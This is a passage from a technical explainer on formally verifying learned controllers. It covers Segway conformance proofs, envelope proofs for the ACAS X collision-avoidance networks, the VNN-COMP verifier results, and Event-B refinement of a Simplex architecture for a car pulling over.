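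The first theorem applies only to controllers that leave little choice, because it requires the network's output to be close to every value the controller permits. At 10 m from the wall, the toy car's control envelope permits any velocity above −10 m/s, and no single velocity is within 0.085 of all of them. The theorem can therefore show that a network copies a controller, but not that it stays inside a broad envelope.

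The second theorem turns the bound into queries for Marabou, the network verifier that Daggitt and colleagues also used. It requires bounded inputs and a monotone specification, meaning here that raising an input never lowers the controller's output. The angle controller is monotone if P and D are not negative. Developers divide each input's range into intervals, and each pair of intervals, one from each input, forms a small box of possible inputs.

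Suppose P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, and consider the box with tilt between 0.50 and 0.51 and rate between 0.20 and 0.21. The controller's output is 0.47 at the lowest corner and 0.48 at the highest. Since the controller is monotone, its output lies between these values everywhere in the box. For ε = 0.085, Marabou searches for a network output that is at least 0.47 + 0.085 = 0.555 or at most 0.48 − 0.085 = 0.395. If there is none, the network is within 0.085 of the controller throughout the box.

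The 2023 paper measured from the opposite corners, which in this example would accept outputs up to 0.565. Such an output could be wrong by almost 0.095 at the lowest corner, so passing that check did not prove conformance within 0.085. The 2025 theorem uses the correct corners. A smaller ε requires smaller boxes, because the controller's variation across a box uses up part of the tolerance.

For the Segway network, the group used 100 intervals and obtained ε = 0.085, with values rescaled to between 0 and 1. Covering every combination of the two inputs takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 boxes. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, which also affected the medical device, so the search has to start 0.000001 beyond ε and the proved bound is 0.085001. Marabou also cannot find the smallest ε that would work, so the network's actual error may be lower.

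### What an error of 0.085 means for the robot

The network's output can differ from the hand-written controller's by up to 8.5% of the full output range. If that range were −100 to 100, the error could reach 17. Both motors receive the angle output with the same sign, so the error changes both wheel speeds equally and affects the robot's balance more than its steering. The error matters most when the robot is nearly upright and needs only a small correction. In that range, the network could output −7 when the hand-written controller would output 10, which would drive the wheels the wrong way.

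The proof does not show whether the robot would stay upright, because it does not model gravity, the wheels or the robot's weight. In 2023, Attala and colleagues wrote that developers choose ε according to the needs of the system. The 2025 paper reports 0.085 as the value obtained from the check and does not relate it to how much error the robot can tolerate and still balance.

The group proved one property of the complete control software with the original controller. If the tilt is within the recoverable range, P is not zero and all other control constants are zero, the software sets both motor speeds to P times the tilt. According to the 2023 paper, conformance means that this property also holds for the version with the network, within a tolerance on the motor speeds.

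That property shows that the software passes the angle output to the motors correctly. It shows little about whether the robot balances, because it applies only when the D term and the speed and rotation controllers are switched off. It also requires a network that conforms to the controller with D = 0, and a network trained to copy a controller with a different D may not conform. The 2025 paper reports verifying only the network component and leaves how its error spreads through the system to future work.

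### How the errors add up

Ordinary refinement is transitive, so a chain of refinements of any length preserves safety, but Attala points out that conformance within ε is not transitive. Suppose that for some input a controller outputs 0.50, a network outputs 0.58 and a compressed copy of the network outputs 0.66. Each output is within 0.085 of the one before, but the last differs from the first by 0.16.

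If one step has a tolerance of ε₁ and the next a tolerance of ε₂, developers can rely only on conformance within ε₁ + ε₂. Exact refinements leave this sum unchanged, but compressing the network or rounding its arithmetic increases it. Attala ran implementations in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 test inputs and found a maximum error of 0.000001. This is far smaller than 0.085, but it is a test result, not a proven bound.

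Errors can also build up over time. Suppose the toy car's controller always outputs a velocity of zero, which is safe, and a network conforms to it within 0.085 m/s. The network could output −0.085 m/s in every cycle, and a car starting 10 m from the wall would hit it after about two minutes. Conformance limits how much the network and the controller differ at the same position, but not how far apart two cars could get over time if one used the network and the other used the controller.

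A system proof therefore has to allow for the error. With T = 1 s, the rule v = −0.8p is safe, and at 0.3 m it gives −0.24 m/s. A network within 0.085 of this could output −0.325 m/s, which would put the car 2.5 cm past the wall after one second. The rule v = −0.8(p − 0.5) steers towards a point half a metre from the wall. After one second the car is at 0.2p + 0.4, which is more than 0.4 m from the wall. This margin allows four successive approximations with errors of up to 0.085 each, which add up to 0.34, but not five.

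The crosswind proof allows for some error in the network, because its condition ψ only requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of the formula x₁ − 2x₀. An equivalent proof for the Segway would have to start from a model of the robot's motion and calculate how much error the robot can tolerate and still balance.

### Which controllers and networks the method covers

A network can replace a controller only if the controller reads all its inputs before producing any output and stores nothing between cycles. The angle controller qualifies because a gyroscope measures the rate of tilt, so it doesn't need to store the previous angle. Many industrial controllers also add up past errors to remove a lasting deviation, which requires storing the sum between cycles. If a model has no suitable controller, Attala's method requires developers to refine the model until it has one.

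The method also needs a specification to compare the network with. A hand-written controller provides one for control tasks, but recognising objects in images has no such formula. The group therefore limits this work to control and lists perception as a future goal.

The translation from the process model to the form used in the Isabelle proofs was still partly manual in 2025. Existing tools could help Isabelle check the proofs that Marabou can produce, but the group had not yet integrated the two programs. Until they are integrated, the combined result depends on trusting Marabou's answer and on people transferring it correctly.

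The checked proofs cover only fully connected ReLU networks. Attala and colleagues say their approach is "suitable for any ANN structure", since process algebra was designed to describe networks of processes. This is plausible for description, but verification is harder to extend because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Attala mentions that a single network could replace all three of the Segway's controllers, which have five inputs between them. With 100 intervals per input, verifying that network would take 10 billion boxes. Researchers have verified much larger networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but the Segway result alone is not evidence that this method scales.

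*Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers*, a talk on the project by Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024), lists reasons to use networks for control, such as learning complex relationships from data and adapting to new conditions. A conformance proof has limited value for these purposes because it shows that the network never differs much from the old controller. A network that found a much better way to balance would fail the check.

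### Robots that adapt themselves

The group also works on robots that change their own software during operation. It takes part in RoboSAPIENS, a European project on safe adaptation. Many adaptive systems use a loop that monitors the robot, analyses the data, plans a change and carries it out. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) explains that the project adds a phase called "Legitimate" to this loop, which checks a proposed change against the safety requirements before the robot applies it.

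*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that automate much of the work such a check would need. The tools translate requirements from a restricted form of English into formal statements, test these against a RoboChart model and add the results to an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, together with the evidence for it. One example is an unscrewing robot that adapts when it finds new types of screw. If the software changes but the requirements stay the same, the tools can update the evidence without human help. In July, RoboStar (2026) also presented a paper on automating assume-guarantee reasoning about robot software in Isabelle.

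Conformance could fit into such a loop. If a robot retrained its angle network, the controller and the system proof would stay the same, and only the box checks would have to run again. But this works only while the right behaviour stays within ε of the old controller's. If a robot adapts because its load or wheels have changed, the right behaviour may lie further away. Developers would then need a new specification and a new proof that the specification is safe.

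## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving that a network stays inside a safe envelope

The Segway network had to stay close to a single hand-written controller. A control envelope gives a network more freedom because it permits every action proved safe, so training can favour the most comfortable or economical ones. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general method for proving that a network stays inside an envelope, and tests it on networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer have since applied the same tools to a car on a highway. Daggitt and colleagues have worked on joining such pairs of proofs inside a theorem prover.

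The method uses VerSAILLE to turn an envelope that has been proved safe into a condition on the network, and Mosaic to check whether the network meets that condition.

### A logic for programs and motion

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic behind KeYmaera X, the prover that can check the toy car's safety proof. Its formulas contain hybrid programs, which combine ordinary instructions with motion described by differential equations. There are seven building blocks:

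| Program | Meaning | Use in a car controller |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e | Reset the clock |
| x := * | Set x to any value | Pick some acceleration |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true | Rule out unsafe accelerations |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x) while Q holds | Drive for at most T seconds |
| α; β | Run α, then β | Decide, then drive |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β | Brake or coast |
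| α* | Repeat α any number of times | Make a trip of any length |

Square brackets have the same meaning as in the toy car's theorem, and ⟨α⟩ψ means that at least one run of α ends with ψ true. An envelope leaves a choice open by setting a variable to any value and then testing whether that value is safe. An execution that fails a test does not count as a run.

Teuber and colleagues explain their method using the example of adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when the cars are getting closer), and a the rate at which v changes. Full braking gives a = B, and the controller makes a decision at least once every T seconds. The cars must never touch, so p must stay positive.

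The invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp > v². The second part means that the gap is longer than v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to brake to the speed of the car in front. Under full braking, 2Bp and v² both change at the rate 2Bv, so their difference stays the same and the invariant survives. (The paper prints ≥ instead of >, but a car that brakes from exactly that limit would end up touching the one in front.)

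Suppose B is 8 m/s², T is 0.5 s and the gap is closing at 20 m/s. The car then needs 25 m to brake. If the gap is 40 m, the car can coast until the next decision, because 30 m will remain. If the gap is 34 m, only 24 m would remain, so coasting would take the car outside the envelope.

The envelope has three options. The car may always brake fully. It may keep its speed if p + Tv is greater than v²/(2B). It may choose any other acceleration within its physical limits if the gap after T seconds will still exceed the braking distance at the new speed, and if the gap doesn't reach zero in the meantime. The safety theorem has the same form as the toy car's:

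p > 0 ∧ 2Bp > v² → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

### From the envelope to a condition on the network

ModelPlex takes the proved envelope and produces a formula that compares the values before a decision with the values after it. If a⁺ is the newly chosen acceleration, the formula for the car is true in three cases:

- a⁺ = B
- a⁺ = 0 and p + Tv > v²/(2B)
- a⁺ is within the car's limits, p + Tv + T²a⁺/2 > (v + Ta⁺)²/(2B), and the gap stays positive until the next decision

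ModelPlex guarantees that whenever this formula is true, the envelope has a run that chooses a⁺. In dL, the formula implies ⟨ctrl⟩(a = a⁺). Mitsch and Platzer designed ModelPlex to check decisions one at a time during operation. VerSAILLE uses the same formula before operation to check whether it holds for every decision the network could make.

The network only has to obey the formula where the invariant holds, since no safe run ever leaves the invariant. The condition on the network is therefore

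invariant → ModelPlex formula

with the network's output in place of a⁺. A verifier searches for values of p and v that satisfy the invariant but for which the network's output makes the formula false. If there are none, the network refines the envelope.

Teuber and colleagues state this conclusion in dL by describing the network as a hybrid program, which they call its "nondeterministic mirror". The program sets a⁺ to any value, tests that this value is the network's output for the current p and v, and copies it to a. The network's safety theorem is the envelope's theorem with the mirror in place of "ctrl".

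The proof is by induction on the number of decisions. Suppose the invariant holds when the network makes a decision. The verifier has shown that this decision satisfies the ModelPlex formula, so the envelope allows it. The motion that follows is therefore a possible motion of the envelope's system, so the invariant still holds at the next decision.

The theorem applies to a wide class of networks, including those whose units use smooth functions such as the sigmoid. If the units compute polynomials or piecewise polynomials, the question is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it eventually. The software covers only ReLU networks.

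Developers can also restrict the theorem to the range of values on which they trained the network by adding a test to the motion that excludes any run that leaves the range. The theorem then doesn't cover a car that reaches a speed outside the range. Unless developers show separately that the car stays within the range, they are assuming that it does.

### Nonlinear conditions and the Mosaic algorithm

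The car's condition contains squares such as v² and combines "and", "or" and "not" in a complicated way, so ordinary network verifiers cannot check it directly. They accept only one set of linear limits on the inputs and a list of forbidden output regions.

Mosaic first adds linear approximations to the nonlinear conditions. For example, if the gap is closing at between 10 and 20 m/s and B is 8 m/s², the braking distance is between 6.25 and 25 m. A gap above 25 m is certainly long enough, and one below 6.25 m is certainly too short. The approximation is inconclusive between these values. Narrower speed ranges reduce the uncertainty but produce more cases.

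The algorithm then divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles. For each tile, it collects all the forbidden outputs into one query for an ordinary verifier. Converting the whole formula to simple cases first would make the verifier analyse the same inputs many times. For one of the aircraft networks, this conversion could produce up to 39 trillion cases, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

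A verifier may report a counterexample that exists only because of the approximation. If the gap is 15 m and closing at 12 m/s, the car needs 9 m to brake, so coasting for a short time may be safe. The approximation allows any braking distance up to 25 m, so the verifier may still report a violation.

Mosaic resolves these cases exactly. Any counterexample lies in a region where each ReLU unit is either always active or always inactive, so the network reduces to one linear formula there. A solver for nonlinear arithmetic can then check the original condition with this formula in place of the network. For the car, the solver has only two unknowns, p and v, however many units the network has.

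If the region contains no real violation, Mosaic discards it and continues. Because Mosaic examines every region that the verifier reports, it is sound, meaning it never labels an unsafe network safe, and complete, meaning it always reaches the correct answer given enough time. One of the two safe aircraft results depended on the exact check, because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

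### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS X is a system the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to warn pilots of possible collisions. Its vertical version issues one of nine advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no action is needed. The other eight tell the pilot not to climb, not to descend, or to climb or descend at at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute, with normal or stronger acceleration. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

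The networks came from earlier work by Kyle Julian and colleagues. Each has six layers of 45 units, and the previous advisory determines which network computes the next one. The envelope came from Jeannin and colleagues, who had already proved it safe in dL and shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. The envelope assumes that the pilot accelerates towards the advised speed at no less than a quarter of gravity, or a third for a strengthened advisory.

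Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight. They covered relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft would come too close horizontally. The ModelPlex conditions contained up to 112 different comparisons.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | First counterexample (hours) |
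|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | None | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | None | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
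| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The number of regions does not measure how likely a collision is, because regions differ in size and some may contain situations that rarely occur in flight. A violation also does not prove that a collision would follow, because an envelope can exclude an action that is safe. But for each of the six unsafe cases, Teuber and colleagues give a specific encounter that ends in a near collision.

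In five of these encounters the network reverses the aircraft's direction. In one, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network now advises a descent at that speed. Six seconds later there is a near collision, which a different advisory would have prevented.

A rough calculation shows why a late reversal is dangerous. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute) and is at the same height as a level intruder that will reach it in six seconds. If it keeps climbing, it will be 150 feet above the intruder. If it reverses at a third of gravity, it continues to rise for 2.3 seconds and takes another 2.3 seconds to return to its starting height. After six seconds it is only about 34 feet below the intruder.

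The two safe results do not make the whole system safe. Each advisory determines which network runs next, so a flight can pass from a safe network to an unsafe one. The network used after "do not climb" may give a safe instruction to climb, and the next network may then reverse it.

### Missing warnings and climbing intruders

Like the earlier envelope proof, the analysis leaves out "clear of conflict", so it shows whether the networks give dangerous instructions but not whether they fail to give necessary ones. A network that always reported "clear of conflict" would pass, even though it would never prevent a collision.

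The safe results also apply only to intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for the two networks that had been safe with level intruders. In one, the network changes its advice from "do not climb" to a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and a near collision follows. The search was not exhaustive, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. For these examples, Teuber and colleagues also interpreted the advised speeds as relative to the intruder rather than absolute, a choice that makes no difference when the intruder is in level flight.

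### Using the counterexamples

Developers can use the counterexample regions to retrain a network. Teuber and colleagues did this with a cruise-control network of four layers of 64 units, which chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. Some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. They resumed training, starting about 13% of the simulated trips inside those regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at very small gaps of up to 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

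Another experiment compared verification with testing. A network learned to steer an airship around obstacles in a turbulent wind, and it completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulation drew each gust at random, so it almost never produced the sequences of gusts that cause a crash, but the envelope has to be safe for every sequence.

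### Comparison with reachability tools

Reachability analysis determines whether a system can get from its starting states to an undesirable one, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of learned robot controllers. Many tools for networks follow a set of possible states forward in time, usually replacing the exact set with a simpler, larger one. These tools cover only a limited period because the excess can grow at each step until the set includes unsafe states the real system cannot reach.

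Teuber and colleagues compared four reachability tools with their own tool, Mosaic, on the retrained cruise-control network. They gave the four tools only 0.009% of the states that Mosaic had covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, about the time between two decisions. The other three were inconclusive in all of the 26 configurations tried. Mosaic took 124 seconds to prove safety for unlimited time, apart from the very small gaps.

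The comparison somewhat favours the envelope method, because the 124 seconds do not include the earlier work of proving the envelope safe by hand. A reachability tool needs no invariant, so it can help when nobody has found one. But the envelope method has an advantage besides speed. Teuber and colleagues also tried to show with NNV that the car never leaves the invariant. NNV could not represent the invariant's curved edge exactly, so they had to leave out states near it. With one choice of settings, NNV then "verified" even the original network that caused crashes, because most of its unsafe actions were in the omitted states.

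General-purpose solvers for nonlinear arithmetic were not a workable alternative. Six of them received the whole network and the condition as one formula, and they ran out of memory, returned "unknown", or reached the 12-hour time limit.

### Why the cost can grow exponentially

The 270 units of an aircraft network allow up to 2^270 combinations of active and inactive units, more than 10^81. In practice most combinations never occur, and many units don't switch between active and inactive within a tile. But verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

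Mosaic also has to solve nonlinear arithmetic, and the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. The exact check uses only the network's inputs as unknowns, so this growth depends on the few inputs rather than the hundreds of units. With M comparisons in the condition, N units and I inputs, the worst-case time is on the order of 2^(M + N + 2^I). Encoding the whole network as nonlinear arithmetic would give 2^(M + 2^(N + I)).

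The current leading verifiers use branch and bound to avoid examining every combination. They calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output for a whole region of inputs. If these limits are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the region, or splits one unit into its active and inactive cases, and tries again. A small region usually needs few splits because most units cannot change state within it.

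The number of units is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on its own. The much larger crosswind network took seconds to verify, but it had only two inputs and a simple linear condition to meet. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 units state of the art for properties that cover all inputs, and cited other work that had reached 100. Verifiers that check only small changes to a single input had already handled networks with hundreds of thousands of units.

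### The scale of network verification in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results from an annual competition. It covers 13 tools and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

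The problems differ greatly in how much of the input space they cover:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs covered by each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Small changes to one image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image |
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space |
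| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole input square |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and tools did not necessarily solve all of them. The lattice networks are an exception to the general pattern, because they have many parameters and their properties cover every input. But they have only two inputs and a special structure in which many weights are zero. Ordinary control networks whose properties cover a whole state space still have only a few thousand parameters, while each aircraft network in the 2024 experiment has about 11,000.

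The difference matters for refinement. A proof about one image shows that small changes to that image do not alter the result, but it does not cover the next image. An envelope proof must show that a property holds for every state in the invariant, because the system may reach any of them. The success with 138 million parameters would therefore not help to verify a controller of that size.

Even properties of single images can be too hard to check. In one set of tests, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to check each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers specially trained to be robust. It failed to finish 2,994 of them, including 14% of the properties for one network. That network classified 85% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove its answer robust for only 60% of them.

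Verification tools have become much faster at problems that were once difficult. The 186 ACAS Xu problems concern an earlier set of collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

Rounding, which the crosswind proof left out, is a problem here too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 organisers responded by checking every counterexample in a fixed software environment. This makes the scoring repeatable, but an aircraft's computer may round differently, so a network proved to stay only just inside its safe envelope could still leave it in operation.

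The 2026 competition also introduced a new format for properties, which allows nonlinear operations and more than one network. One new problem set contains 50 nonlinear properties of an adaptive cruise-control network, with a total time limit of 1.4 hours. The old format could not express such properties, which is why Teuber and colleagues had to build Mosaic around existing verifiers. If more tools support the new format, developers will be able to give a verifier the condition that ModelPlex produces without translating it into thousands of linear queries.

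## A car pulling over: refinement around an unverified controller

The collision-avoidance networks were small enough for a verifier to check, but the software that plans a car's path through traffic may not be. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, left such a controller unverified and used refinement to prove that the system around it keeps the car safe. In their example, a car has to change lanes twice and stop at a given point on the shoulder.

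### The Simplex architecture

The car's software follows the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The advanced controller is designed for comfort and progress as well as safety, and may use machine learning. The fallback controller follows a simple rule that developers can prove safe. A decision module reads the car's position and speed once per cycle and selects which controller drives the car.

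The toy car's runtime monitor compared each velocity the network chose with the control envelope. This decision module checks only the state of the car, not what the advanced controller has chosen. It switches to the fallback while the car could still recover from the worst that controller could physically do. As a result, in the same state it takes control away from a cautious controller as early as from a reckless one.

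*Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) develops proof rules for this architecture in a logic for driving programs. Kobayashi and colleagues wanted a model closer to an implementation, one that includes the delay between deciding to switch and switching.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

The fallback needs rules for when it must act and what it must do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed such rules, called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They doubted that test drives could establish safety, because showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

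RSS formalises the legal duty of care, so that a car following it never causes an accident. It does not aim to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS has five rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind". For each situation, it defines a safety condition and a "proper response" for when that condition is about to fail.

For one car following another, the condition is a minimum distance:

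d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 m before it reacts, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the minimum distance is 56.5 m.

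The safety proof is an induction over time. Two cars can collide only after the distance between them has become unsafe, and the proper response prevents a collision from that moment on. But the proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m, and the rear car is 5 m short of the distance it needs to stop. An unlimited B would remove the assumption but raise the minimum distance to 81.5 m, the same as behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, so they want regulators to set reasonable values.

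Their proof was written by hand. In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) corrected a small error that an engineer at a car-parts company had pointed out in the derivation. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later proved the rule for two cars in one lane in KeYmaera X. They also refined the resulting envelope into controllers that make a single choice in each state and compiled these to Python in a way that preserves the safety proof.

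The original rules do not help a car reach a destination. A car that only keeps its distance from the one ahead could stay in its lane forever and never reach the shoulder. In 2022, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (2022) announced goal-aware RSS, which covers manoeuvres with a goal. For the pull-over, it has four stages:

1. Get ready to merge between two cars in the next lane.
2. Change to that lane.
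3. Change to the shoulder.
4. Stop at the target.

Developers work backwards from the last stage, because each stage has to end in a state from which the next can begin safely. The proofs of the stages then combine into one proof of the whole manoeuvre. However, *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that every driving scenario needs its own rule and proof.

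### Three machines for stopping at the target

Kobayashi and colleagues explain their approach using stage 4, in which the car is already on the shoulder. Here d now means the distance to the target, and the car can stop in time if d ≥ v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with b = 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. They developed the controller in three Event-B machines, each refining the one before.

The first machine has two variables, the car's position and speed, and models the whole controller as one event that gives them new values each cycle. The invariant requires the car not to pass the target, to keep to the speed limit and to be able to stop in time. The event's guard requires the new values to satisfy the same conditions and to be physically possible, so proving that the event preserves the invariant is trivial. This machine is a control envelope, and showing that a real controller stays inside it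 comes later.

The second machine records which controller is in charge and splits the event into four, one for each combination of current and next controller. Each new event must have a guard at least as strong as the original event's. The car must still be able to stop in time after a cycle, whatever the advanced controller does during it.

Nobody has a description of what the advanced controller will do, so the proof needs a new invariant. Whenever the advanced controller is in charge, the car must still be able to stop after one cycle of full acceleration. With a = 2 m/s² and one-second cycles, a car at 20 m/s travels 21 m, reaches 22 m/s and then needs 60.5 m to stop, so at least 81.5 m must remain. If the car accelerates less, it travels less far and ends up slower, so that distance is enough whatever the controller chooses.

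Any event that leaves the advanced controller in charge must make this invariant true again for the next cycle, when the car may accelerate fully again. The decision module therefore has to look two cycles ahead. In two seconds the car travels 44 m and reaches 24 m/s, and it then needs another 72 m to stop. The module must switch to the fallback if less than 116 m remains. Kobayashi and colleagues discovered this condition while trying to prove that the invariant holds after every such event.

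The table follows a car whose advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can:

| Time | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed, looking two cycles ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | 20 m/s | 116 m | Advanced controller stays in charge |
| 1 s | 99 m | 22 m/s | 132.5 m | Fallback takes over after this cycle |
| 2 s | 76 m | 24 m/s | – | Fallback is driving |

At 24 m/s the car needs 72 m to stop, so the fallback takes over with 4 m to spare. If the module checked only one cycle ahead, it would leave the advanced controller driving at 20 m/s with 82 m left. A second later, with 61 m left, it would select the fallback, but the advanced controller would still drive for one more cycle. The fallback would then take over at 24 m/s with 38 m left and overrun the target by 34 m.

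The third machine specifies that the fallback keeps the car's speed constant for d/v − v/(2b) seconds and then brakes at b for v/b seconds. In the example, the car cruises for a sixth of a second, brakes for six seconds and stops exactly at the target.

The events for the fallback describe only the car's motion. They no longer require the car to be able to stop in time, so the developers must prove that its motion meets this requirement. They can use the invariant that the remaining distance equals the cruising distance plus the braking distance. If at least one full cycle of cruising is left, another cycle uses up only cruising distance and leaves the braking distance unchanged.

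The fallback can also return control if the two-cycle condition becomes true again. In this stage, that can happen only in the fallback's first cycle, after the advanced controller has slowed the car in its own last cycle. It can't happen later because cruising uses up distance without reducing speed, and braking starts only when there is no distance to spare.

### Changing lanes behind another car

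The second case study covers stage 3, in which the car moves to the shoulder while following another car. Kobayashi and colleagues use the same three steps. They assume the lane change takes a fixed time, which avoids modelling sideways movement, and they include the distance to the car ahead in the invariant.

Suppose the car drives at 16 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s, with the same braking limits as before. Over the next two cycles, the car travels 36 m and reaches 20 m/s, and it then needs 50 m to stop. The car ahead travels 40 m in that time and could then stop in 25 m. The advanced controller can stay in charge only if the gap is at least 21 m and the target is at least 86 m away.

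At the end of this stage, the car has to be slow enough for stage 4 to begin. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s, with 100 m to the target and 3 s of the lane change left. Under the fallback formula, it cruises for 2.5 s and then brakes for 0.5 s. It finishes the lane change at 18 m/s with 40.5 m left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

Stage 2 is similar, but the car must consider a car ahead in each lane. Stage 1 is harder, because the car may need to speed up to pass one car or slow down to follow another. Kobayashi and colleagues represent all four possible responses as a single sequence of accelerating, cruising and braking, each of any length. They reused this strategy from stage to stage but not the models, because the safety conditions and the cars to consider differ between stages.

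They had to prove every obligation by hand, and they do not report how many there were. The automatic provers in Rodin, the Event-B tool, work poorly with the language extension needed for models with real numbers. Language models may reduce this work. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that plans a chain of refinements from requirements in ordinary English, proposes the invariants that link one machine to the next, and repairs models when a check or proof fails. The prover still checks the result, but it can't check whether the formal requirements match the meaning of the English ones.

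Kobayashi and colleagues consider the division into steps essential, because each proof dealt with only one kind of difficulty. The switching condition is the best evidence for this, since it came from a proof obligation that contained no details of the fallback's manoeuvre.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes almost nothing about the advanced controller, so the controller's size and training don't matter, and developers can retrain it without redoing any of the proof. The car could even use a learned controller that had failed every attempt to verify it.

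The model requires the advanced controller to obey the speed limit, the one requirement that physics does not enforce. The guards for the controller's events include this limit, so the model does not cover a controller that drives faster. A simple limiter on the controller's output could enforce the limit, but developers would then have to verify the limiter too.

The other assumptions concern the car and its surroundings:

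- **Acceleration.** Suppose the car is at 20 m/s with 116 m left, and a downhill slope lets it accelerate at 3 m/s² instead of 2. The fallback takes over at 26 m/s with 70 m left. It needs 84.5 m and overruns the target by 14.5 m.
- **Timely switching.** If the acceleration limit holds but the switch comes one cycle late, the fallback takes over at 26 m/s with 47 m left and overruns by 37.5 m.
- **Braking.** The car must be able to brake at 4 m/s². On an icy road where it manages only 2 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 m instead of 50 m.
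- **Exact measurements.** The proof uses the car's true position and speed. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding a margin for sensor errors, but they did not model one.

Braking harder, at about 4.8 and 7.2 m/s² respectively, would still stop the car in the first two cases. The fallback brakes gently, so a real car would have braking power in reserve, but the proof does not cover using it.

The assumption that other cars drive at constant speed is a more serious problem, and the model's distance formula also leaves out the response time ρ. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, 25 m apart, which the formula accepts. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the fallback keeps cruising for one more second before braking, the car behind needs 70 m to stop but has only 50 m. The original RSS rule accounts for the response time and requires a gap of 56.5 m. The proof for the lane change is therefore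 weaker than the rule it is based on.

The fallback must also have a safe action available at every moment. In stage 4 it can always brake if the shoulder is free. In stage 1 it needs a gap in the next lane. If there is none, the condition for starting the manoeuvre is false and the proof does not apply.

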